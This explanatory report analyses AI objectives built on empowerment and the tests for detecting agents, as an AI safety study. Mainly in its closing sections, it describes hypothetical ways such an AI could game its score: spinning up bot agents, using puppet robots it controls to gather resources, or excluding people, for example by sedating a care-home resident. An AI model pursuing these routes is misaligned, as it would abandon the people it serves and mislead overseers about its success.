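# How an AI built to empower others could satisfy its objective with fake or trivial agents

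## What is an other-empowering AI, and why must it detect agents?

An other-empowering AI is an AI whose objective is to increase the power of other agents. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and thereby affects what happens next, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or computer program. This objective may avoid the old AI safety problem that nobody knows how to write down human values or make a machine learn them reliably. People who want very different things can mostly use the same means, such as health, money, knowledge and freedom of movement. A machine could supply more of those means without knowing what anyone will do with them, but it would still have to identify the agents it is meant to empower.

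Suppose an operator tells such a system to empower the agents around it. The system rents a server, fills it with a million simple programs, or bots, and gives each bot a wide choice of moves in a small simulated world. It adds up the power of every agent within reach, finds that the total has risen enormously, and reports success, though nobody outside the server is better off. Nothing in the instruction rules this out, because the operator didn't limit it to people and the bots choose among actions that have different results.

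### Empowerment as a quantity

The word "empowerment" has a technical sense here, which goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a utility function that engineers would not have to redesign for every new task, and they noticed that several familiar goods have something in common. Sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Counting the available actions does not capture this, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore took a measure from the theory of communication, channel capacity. A sender transmits a signal, a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it, and the capacity of the channel is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the transmitted one. In their use of the idea an agent's actions are the transmitted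 signal, and what the agent's sensor reads some steps later is the received one:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later observation or state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), or the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Maximizing over p(a) finds the action probabilities for which the outcome reveals the most about the action.

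If an agent has four actions and each always leads to a different outcome, knowing the action removes all doubt about the outcome, so H(S′|A) is 0 and the mutual information is just H(S′). This is largest when the agent picks each action a quarter of the time, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, the outcome is certain whatever the agent does, and empowerment is 0 bits. If two actions lead to one outcome and the other two lead to another, empowerment is 1 bit. Unreliability also reduces empowerment. If each of the four actions works as intended half the time and otherwise produces one of the four outcomes at random, empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45.

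*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) explains zero empowerment with an agent that has a hundred actions but perceives the same result from all of them, and so has no control over the world. The paper also describes an agent on an open grid that can stand still or step to any of four neighbouring cells, and that senses its own position. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps, log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), which is about 2.3 bits for one step and 5.9 for five. Adding a box that the agent can push and see raises the five-step figure to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can also affect where the box ends up, but a box that it can't see leaves the figure unchanged.

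Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), stress that the action distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum differs from the one the agent acts by. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise describes this distribution as a device for scoring a state. An agent that never uses its options therefore scores as high as one that does. The measure also does not distinguish useful effects from useless ones. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature in permanent darkness that can make a flash its own eyes detect. The flash adds to the creature's empowerment even if it serves no purpose.

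These properties were harmless in the original setting, where the agent was given and the problem was to compare its situations. They matter more when a machine has to find the agents itself. Empowerment doesn't require goals, beliefs or feelings, only a channel that carries outputs to later states. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 proposal to build AI on this measure, pointed out that one can compute empowerment even for an output channel that no agent controls, and the result will look as if an agent did control it. A high empowerment value is therefore not evidence that an agent is present.

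### The argument for empowering others

Klyubin and colleagues envisioned an agent that seeks its own empowerment. Others later applied the measure to empowering someone else, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) lists several papers that give an AI the task of empowering an individual human. The boldest argument for doing so is Jacob Cannell's, in the 2022 post just mentioned. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any long-term goal will seek much the same means, above all power. If so, the plan that gives a person the most power over the long run is close to the plan that best serves the person's goals, whatever they are. In the discussion, Cannell stated this as a limit, using a discount factor that measures how much a person cares about each later moment relative to the one before.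 He argued that as this factor approaches 1, so that the distant future counts as much as today, planning for power and planning for the person's real values converge for a wide class of values. He therefore concluded that "Safe AI does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values."

The "almost" in Cannell's title refers to a limit he accepts. People also want things now, and an AI that optimized only for their long-term power would always favor saving over spending. One commenter objected that such an AI would aim for its owner to accumulate resources and never use them, and to want to live that way. Another asked what it would do with someone who had lived a long life and wished to die. Cannell replied that learned models of human wishes could cover the short term, and he granted that the convergence fails for an agent bent on suicide. These are serious objections to using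 empowerment as a stand-in for welfare, but they all assume that the AI has identified the right person and is pursuing the wrong goal for that person.

Cannell addresses how an AI finds other agents when he compares a selfish AI with an altruistic one. Both learn a world model, which predicts how the world will unfold under different plans. Each predicted state contains representations of agents, including the AI itself. The selfish AI locates itself in that state and passes that part to a module that estimates empowerment, while the altruistic AI does the same with the other agents. Each then chooses the plan with the highest estimate. Cannell claims that at least one of four propositions must be true: instrumental convergence fails, approximate empowerment is useless to an advanced AI, such an AI will not model itself and others, or the difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI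 is this small. A commenter replied that all four could be false, and Cannell does argue more that the first three are implausible than that the list is complete. His comparison still describes two possible machines even if the list is incomplete.

Cannell argues that nearly every technical objection to a human-empowering AI also applies to a self-empowering one, so whatever makes the dangerous AI feasible makes the benign one feasible too. This is fair for most of the machinery, since both need a good world model and a workable estimate of empowerment. The argument is much less convincing for identifying whom to empower. An AI that loses track of which body and outputs are its own will plan badly, and training can use the bad results to correct it. An AI that mistakes bots for people can still predict the bots accurately and plan well, and its score goes up, so training may have nothing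 to correct.

### The objective in five parts

For an other-empowering AI, a computation of the objective runs through five parts in this order:

1. The world model takes a candidate plan and predicts the states that would follow.
2. The agency detector goes through each predicted state and returns a list of the things in it that count as agents.
3. The empowerment estimator assigns each entry on the list a number of bits.
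4. The aggregation rule combines those numbers into one score.
5. The planner compares the scores of many candidate plans and carries out the best.

The score of a state s is F({Eᵢ(s) : i in D(s)}), where D(s) is the detector's list, Eᵢ(s) is the empowerment of entry i, and F is the aggregation rule. The detector may be a hand-written rule, a classifier trained on examples, or an implicit part of the world model with no clear boundary, but some part of the system must identify the agents. Cannell observes that to compute an agent's empowerment over a stretch of future, one must first locate that agent in the predicted states. The detector therefore operates on the futures the AI is considering. Many of these will be unlike anything anyone has seen, and the plan being evaluated partly determines what they contain.

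Exact channel capacity takes a lot of computation, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged the standard algorithm too slow for use on a working robot. One substitute, by Du and colleagues, measures how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. The choice of S′ also matters. Cannell notes that if S′ is sensor readings, a mirror or a computer command that echoes its input easily gives an agent a great deal of empowerment. For that reason, later authors often use the state of the world instead.

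*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent's empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. What one person's action leads to depends on what the others do. Even with a separate number for each person, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, which sets how much one person's gain makes up for another's loss. Cannell left this choice open, and wondered whether treating humanity as one coordinated agent might be enough.

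*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the most developed answer so far. It replaces channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could attain, weighted by how reliably the person could attain each. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so the four certain outcomes above would again give 2 bits if each were a goal. Individuals are then combined by the rule P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is one person's power, the sum runs over all people, and the parameter ξ sets how strongly the rule protects the weakest. The model takes the set of humans as an input. Heitzig and Potham remark only near the end that identifying who counts as human is likely to become an issue in very large contexts, as it is in welfare theory.

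The score depends heavily on that input. For two people with 2 bits each, a plain sum gives a score of 4, and adding one bot with 10 bits raises it to 14. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1, the two people score 1 bit and adding the bot lowers that to 0.997, so the server full of bots would not raise the score. But removing one of the two people from the original list raises the score from 1 bit to 2. Heitzig and Potham hold the population fixed, so neither comparison arises within their model, but both would arise in any system that used their rule with a detector in place of the fixed set.

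The planner determines how flaws in the other parts affect what the AI does. A weak planner that compares three everyday plans may never consider a future in which the detector fails, but one that searches millions of plans for the highest score will favour such futures if they exist, because they score well. Heitzig and Potham have their AI maximise only softly, which means it is more likely to choose better plans but doesn't always choose the best. They do this partly because some actions will seem empowering by their metric without being so. They also warn that training the world model could make it drift towards "convenient" inaccuracies, and so towards wishful thinking.

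### Empower whom or what?

The detector determines whom the AI tries to empower, because the estimator scores only the entities the detector passes to it. The score includes every entity on that list, even those nobody would care about, and leaves out all others, whatever happens to them. With the same world model, estimator and planner, an AI could serve humanity, one family or a rack of bots, depending on the detector.

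Under the heading "Empower whom or what?", Cannell asks whether such an AI would work for all of humanity, or for animals, aliens, the Earth as a whole, the dead or fictional beings. He answers that it might, depending on how broadly and generically it recognizes agency. He thinks broader conceptions are probably more robust in the long term, and notes that some humans extend their concern to animals, plants and imaginary persons. Elsewhere in the post, he says that an AI with a narrow list of specific humans to empower might try to end human reproduction, since children would use resources without adding to its score. A broader target would weaken that tendency, and he says the result depends on the definition of agency used.

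Cannell is optimistic about finding such a definition. One of several existing formal tests for agency treats agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Cannell proposes a related definition, in which agents are systems that maintain high channel capacity from their outputs to future states, and concludes that agency is "relatively easy to recognize". But this definition makes the second part of the objective a copy of the third. If high empowerment makes something an agent, then anything a planner builds to score well on empowerment automatically qualifies, including the million bots, and the detector no longer works as a separate check.

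A broad definition of agency also makes agents harder to count. Cannell calls agency a fluid, hierarchical concept, in which the two halves of a brain can act as separate agents, and so can corporations and other groups. A firm of a hundred people might then count as one agent, a hundred, or a hundred and one (the people plus the firm). If the score is a plain sum over agents, these choices give different totals for the same people in the same situation, and a planner could raise its score by rearranging them.

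Cannell is more guarded in the discussion. When a commenter asked for a formal version of altruistic empowerment, he sketched one but said it lacked a guarantee that the power function picks out the same agents as the utility function the designers really want, and keeps hold of them over time. That, he wrote, "seems like much of the challenge". The two remarks are compatible because they concern different tasks. It may well be easy to recognise that something is an agent, but the objective needs a detector that identifies the intended beneficiaries, the people and any others the designers meant the AI to serve, and nothing in the formula for channel capacity picks those out.

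### Goodhart's law and spoofing

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people aim at the measure itself. This happens because the measure was reliable under ordinary conditions, and a determined search for high scores leads away from those conditions.

Cannell replies that optimising empowerment hard should do less damage than optimising anything else, because empowerment is by construction the proxy on which the plans of nearly all reasonable utility functions converge. Even if he is right, this convergence is between an agent's power and that same agent's goals. An AI that maximises a person's power over a long enough horizon may also serve her ends, but she can't infer from this that the AI is maximising her power rather than that of something else on its list of agents. Goodhart's law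 can therefore apply to how the AI detects agents even if it doesn't apply to empowerment.

This report calls that failure "spoofing", which means raising the score by changing what the system counts as an agent instead of by empowering the intended beneficiaries. The bots on the server are one example. Another is exclusion, in which the AI raises its score by causing a person to no longer count, as in the calculation with two people. Spoofing doesn't require an intent to deceive, because a planner that only ranks plans by score will choose a spoofed plan if it ranks highest.

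An empowerment objective can lead to bad outcomes even without spoofing. One of Cannell's commenters imagined an AI that seats a person in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the output to settle the fate of the universe. Her actions would have an enormous range of distinct effects, but she could not steer any of them towards anything she wanted. The detector has correctly identified her as someone to empower. The error is in the estimator, so even a perfect detector would not help her.

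The extra entities on a list of agents may be trivial agents or fake ones, and the remedy depends on which they are. If the designers' definition of an agent covers simple bots, the bots on the server are trivial agents. The detector is then correct to list them, and better training would only make it find them more reliably. If the definition requires more than the bots have, and the detector reacts to some outward sign, such as a cursor that seems to move by choice, they are fake agents and the detector is wrong.

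An outside observer could in principle test a plan for spoofing by scoring its predicted result twice, first for everything on the detector's list and then for the intended beneficiaries alone. If only the first score rises, the gain is spoofed. Anyone can do this in the server example, because we are told who the people are. A deployed AI can identify the beneficiaries only through its detector, so its two scores would be identical.

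## How can a machine tell an agent from an object?

A world model predicts what will happen, but its predictions don't label which things are agents. Dobrev (2020), in *Language for Description of Worlds*, imagines a learner that sees a chessboard one square at a time and never directly observes a piece or an opponent. It has to infer the pieces from their properties and the opponent from the opponent's actions. An agency detector has to make the same kind of inference, and it needs a rule for deciding when an agent is present. Cannell expected this to be easy, and it is for people and rocks, but the published tests give conflicting results even for thermostats.

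### Predicting a thing by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. One can predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, which he called the intentional stance. On this view, something is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to predict its behavior.

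*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A mechanical description of the neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. The thermostat falls in between, because "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance, so it only just passes his test.

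Dennett left it to the observer to judge which stance works better. Orseau and colleagues replaced that judgement with a calculation:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system pursues a goal, averaged over all the goals considered. D is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a "device", a system that responds mechanically to its inputs, averaged over all the mechanical rules considered. The formula assumes that agents and devices are equally likely before anyone observes the behaviour.

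The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A mechanical rule picks the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. The possible goals were the four balloons. Both explanations allowed for some random deviation. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

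| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
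| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means the goal explanation made the behaviour about 940 times as probable, which puts the probability of an agent at 99.9%. The verdicts look sensible, but they depend on what the experimenters put on the two lists. The figure of 30.30 comes from a version that lets an agent change its mind. Without this, the agent figure was 92.14, and the same path would have counted as a device's. The four goals also did not include avoiding walls, which one might say the wall-follower wants to do.

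Something simpler than a thermostat can pass this test. The experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves, so a fixed list of moves that leads straight to a balloon passes at 99.9%, even though the moves would stay the same if someone moved the balloon.

If the lists included every computable rule and goal, the answer would depend on how much weight each one gets. A natural choice is to give shorter programs more weight. But a short program can turn any goal into a mechanical rule, so an agent is never much harder to describe as a device. If one also penalises rules that take long to compute, everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the computation that the agent description uses for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call their definition of agency relative because the answer depends on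 choices like these, which the observer makes.

### Changing what an action does

A machine can't tell from a record of behaviour whether a result was a goal or an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe as well as anything designed to, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

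Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left.

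Besides checking for that change of policy, the experimenter must check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice no longer affects anything, since this shows that it was adapting for the sake of the result. Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If its position had no bearing on whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

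A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat AI systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stops adapting once training ends.

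A program of about ten lines can meet this definition of an agent, though the thermostat does not. Suppose the program has two buttons, one of which lights a lamp. It tries both from time to time and otherwise presses the one that has lit the lamp more often recently, or the left one if there is a tie. If someone swaps the wires, the program soon changes buttons. If someone disconnects both buttons from the lamp, it goes back to the left one, whatever the lamp does. The program is an agent by this definition because it adapts to the effects of its actions, and only when they have effects.

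Kenton and colleagues proved that their method finds the right agents under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent in the system responds optimally to each change. When the assumptions fail, the method can identify agents that aren't there. They worked through examples on paper and did not run the method on a real system. The method requires changing how each part of a system works while holding the others fixed, which nobody can do to a city. They note that such experiments are easy to run in software simulations. A world model is a kind of simulation, so an AI built to empower others could run the test on simulated people, but the results would be only as accurate as its predictions of how real people learn.

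One of the examples where the method fails is especially relevant to an AI meant to help someone. In it, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it cannot observe directly. Because the two share one goal, the method attributes all their decisions to a single agent. A detector built this way could fail to distinguish a devoted assistant from the person it serves.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

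MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea and turned it into a number. They start with a possible goal and predict how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with some level of competence and were otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the actual behaviour than a random guess does, at whatever level of competence fits best:

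score = max over β of E[ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and p(action) is the predicted probability, which is proportional to e raised to β times the expected value of the action, where β represents competence. For example, a mouse might go towards the cheese 80% of the time, where cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

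A test of the measure used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the player towards it. A good player's score fell towards zero as it was made to act randomly more of the time. Widening the target area made it easier to reach, so even the best player scored lower for that goal, because success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the goal that fitted best. The player always headed for the nearest target squares, so the algorithm could assign it the narrower goal of reaching just those.

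The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so a program that makes a hundred perfect two-way choices could score 69, while a person seen making one such choice could score no more than 0.69. A detector with a single threshold would favour whatever makes many predictable choices. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers as possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the highest possible score if its own actions can count as its goal. A program that prints the same letter forever would then get the highest score for the goal of printing that letter. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the list of possible goals, but someone still has to decide what goes on that list.

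Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize the measure using the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The measure gives zero here, which seems right if it measures evidence of a goal, because nothing the mouse could do would reveal what it wants. The zero is a more serious problem for an AI built to empower others, because a detector based on this measure would tend to overlook the people with the least power. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so someone whose choices make no difference to anything she cares about would score zero however much she cares.

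Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger objection using the example of two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on its guess about the other. A world full of people consists largely of such cases, and known methods for handling them take exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

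### Importance as a sign of agency

In *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong worries that an agent could hide almost anywhere, such as in internet traffic, and that nobody could say what to look for. He suggests looking for an agent's consequences. He imagines a snapshot of the world at one moment, and someone who wants to gather resources but can learn or change only a little of what is in it. The agent is whatever part of the snapshot would be most valuable for that person to know about or change. To find subagents, which are agents created by the original one, he suggests tracking where this value lies over time. If it suddenly jumps from one place to another, an agent may have created a subagent.

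Armstrong considers that an AI might cheat by basing its behaviour on the position of every atom in the solar system, which would make every atom important. He suggests imagining the AI gone and checking whether the atoms still matter. This would defeat that trick, but his proposal is a sketch that he never tested, and he calls the definition underspecified.

A commenter told Armstrong that his definition "is really a definition of powerful things". Armstrong had already partly conceded this when he wrote that anything it picked out by mistake must also be very important. An asteroid heading for Earth would easily qualify as an agent, even though it has no goals. This mistake is tolerable for Armstrong's purpose of spotting a dangerous superintelligence, because we would want to know about the asteroid too. Confusing power with agency is much worse in a system for empowering people, because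 those who most need more power are the least likely to be identified as agents.

### A classifier trained on examples

Designers could avoid defining an agent by training a classifier on examples of agents and non-agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe such an attempt by Xu and Rivera (2024), who trained some AI models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse feedback leads to goal-directedness, so the labels are only as good as that assumption. The classifier's robustness is also hard to check because there are no exact criteria for the right answer.

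Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. The same goal can take many internal forms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that gets cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the experiment tested whether classifiers could tell two goals apart, not whether they could tell a system with goals from one without any. It also used raw weights rather than network activity, which Xu and Rivera had used.

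For the other tests, we can work out the simplest system that would pass from the definition, but nobody can do this in advance for a trained classifier, because anything that resembles the positive examples in the features the classifier happened to learn will pass. Whether such a classifier could stay reliable against a planner that searches for these cases is a separate problem.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

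In each of these tests, someone first had to make choices, such as which goals to list or which outcomes to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They use a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Whether a system has any one of these features, they argue, depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior choices about how to look at the system.

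- **Boundary.** The stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, one could draw the line around the whole neural network or only around its last few layers.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own fall. But in a formal model the answer depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.
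- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if its goal were to set it to 20 degrees. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, one needs some further principle.
- **Adaptation.** A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

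If agency requires all four, whether something is an agent depends on the frame too. Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The case for boundaries and variables is the most convincing. For instance, MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without separate variables for how each part works, and that Kenton's method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The case for goals is less convincing because it shows only that one can attribute a goal to a broken thermostat, not that this description is as good as any other. The goal predicts nothing beyond "it always outputs 20".

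Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that such a view makes agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. That doesn't quite follow, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two observers who use the same frame still agree on how fast a train is going. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

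A detector has to give one answer, so either the designers or the AI must choose the frame. If the designers fix it in advance, the AI will apply it even to future worlds for which they would have chosen a different one. If the AI chooses whichever frame predicts best, the number of agents may change with the level of detail in its predictions, which is the same counting problem as with the firm of a hundred people. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which one part picks actions and another part rates them. A detailed model of the system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they regard both models as accurate.

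### Stricter definitions in 2026

Several recent papers try to define agency by what happens inside a system. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. A system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that alone isn't enough. The paper lists simple on-off thermostats under both Class I and Class II, so their class is unclear, but they aren't agents in either case. Other authors do count thermostats as agents. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) calls the thermostat a standard example of the simplest kind of agent in the classification from Russell and Norvig's well-known AI textbook.

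The lamp program shows that the new criterion still has the problem of frames. The program's rule for choosing a button seems to change with experience, which would put it in Class III. But one could equally say that it follows one fixed rule, "press the button with the better recent record", and that only the stored record changes, which would put it in Class II. Abel and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the idea of adaptation.

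*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) rejects tests that rely on an outside observer, partly because they don't explain how an agent initiates an action. It adds that if an external agent must draw the line between a system and its surroundings, another must draw the line around that agent, and so on without end. The paper looks instead for laws that hold only at the level of the whole agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires a standing intent, perception of the situation, a judgement of what is significant, a choice within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any of these five is not an agent, however capable it is. But the five may be present only as "partial structures", so how much the test rules out depends on how partial they may be.

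### Goals without personhood

All these tests check how a system behaves or how it works inside, and none checks whether it is a person. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition under the name "functional agency" and says that it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences. Kagan and colleagues hold that two systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, but that this does not make them morally equal.

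Tests for goals can also miss people. Someone under anaesthetic does not adapt to anything, and Kenton and colleagues observe that humans can be almost perfect agents in some situations and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. The lamp program passes Kenton's test every time without any trick, so under that definition it is a trivial agent rather than a fake one. A designer who wants to exclude it has to add another condition, such as being human or being able to suffer, which none of these tests can check.

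## By what routes could the AI score well without serving people?

An agency detector can mistakenly list something that isn't an agent, such as a recording of purposeful movement, or leave out a person. Even a detector that makes neither mistake can help nobody. For example, it can correctly list the ten-line lamp program, which is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Imagine a care home run by an other-empowering AI, whose designers meant it to serve the forty residents. All three cases could occur there:

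| What is in the building | An agent by the designers' definition? | Did they mean to serve it? | On the detector's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A screen character that replays recorded moves | No | No | Yes | Fake agent |
| A program that learns which switch lights a lamp | Yes | No | Yes | Trivial agent |
| A resident who communicates by blinking, too slowly for the detector | Yes | Yes | No | Excluded person |

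A perfectly accurate detector would exclude the screen character and include the resident, but it would still count the program. Excluding the program would require a narrower definition.

Even a perfect agent detector protects people only if they meet its definition of an agent. If that definition requires agents to adapt, an AI could exclude a resident by sedating her, and the detector would still be applying the definition correctly.

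The AI could score well without serving the residents if it created new agents, favoured existing agents that are easy to empower, or redefined who counts. Cannell and his commenters discuss parts of these routes. The rest follows from the five-part objective rather than from experiments.

### Creating agents

The measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed applies to "any sensorimotoric apparatus", so a program that reads one number and writes another would qualify. The care-home AI could create such bots just by writing code and running it on a computer it has access to. The detector's list of agents can be any length, so adding bots would raise the AI's score if the aggregation rule rewards a longer list.

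At first, an observer would learn little from seeing the AI acquire computers. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* predicts that altruistic and selfish AIs will follow similar plans early on, because both need resources and abilities before they can do much else. Cannell thinks an AI should probably start by improving itself. A bot-building AI would look the same at this stage as one that helps people. An observer could tell them apart later by checking what the computers run and whether any resident can do something she couldn't do before.

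The AI can use the same program for every bot. Suppose it starts 1,000 copies, each in its own small world with four moves that lead to four different outcomes. Each copy has 2 bits of empowerment, so a plain sum gives 2,000 bits. But if the copies contain no randomness and receive the same inputs, they all make the same move, and the whole collection can end up in only four ways, which is 2 bits. The sum is higher because adding the scores assumes that each copy chooses independently of the others. The AI could make the copies behave differently by giving each its own string of random numbers, but they would still be of no use to anybody.

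It is also unclear whether to count the copies as a thousand agents or one. Cannell says two agents with the same goal and world model would still have separate action channels, and therefore separate empowerment scores. But he says they would also coordinate so closely that they would be no more different than the two halves of a brain.

### Puppets

A puppet is an entity that the detector counts as a separate agent even though the AI determines its behaviour. In the care home, this might be a robot porter that has its own body, voice and computer account but acts only as the AI commands. If the AI gives the porter keys, a budget and the authority to place orders, the AI's score for empowering others rises. But the AI decides how the porter uses them, so it has in effect given them to itself.

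Suppose the porter has 16 possible actions, each with a different result, so its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Let B be the AI's command, A the porter's action and S′ the later state of the world. If the AI can command any action and the porter always obeys, the AI can bring about any of the results, so it has 4 bits of control through the porter. The porter's own contribution is I(A; S′|B), the information its action carries about the result once the command is known. This is 0 because the command determines the action.

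The score doesn't reflect this because the formula for empowerment includes A and S′ but not B. Cannell notes that the simple formula treats an agent as a black box outside the world that can always output any sequence of bits. He was thinking of an agent that someone might unplug or take apart, but under the same assumption the porter counts as having 16 free choices when it has none.

David Abel, who led the work on *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, has proposed a second quantity, plasticity, that would help describe puppets. Plasticity is the influence of what an agent takes in on what it does, the opposite direction from empowerment. According to SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), he treats the two as basic properties of agents and has proved that no agent can maximise both at once. A puppet is an extreme case of plasticity because the AI's commands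 determine everything it does, but an objective that rewards only empowerment doesn't measure this.

Control can also be partial. If the AI narrows the 16 actions to four and a resident chooses among those, she contributes at most 2 of the 4 bits. If she always follows the AI's advice because she trusts it, her contribution by this calculation is 0, the same as the porter's. Unlike the porter, she could still refuse, but a record of their behaviour would not show this difference, so it is hard to tell an obedient person from a puppet.

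To use puppets, the AI needs bodies or accounts that the detector treats as separate without tracing where their commands come from. The AI doesn't need to deceive anyone, since the home might have bought the robots for it. An observer would see an AI whose helpers never disagree with it. Cannell says that an AI truly seeking to empower someone would also give that person power over the AI. The porter has no such power, because it could switch the AI off only if the AI told it to.

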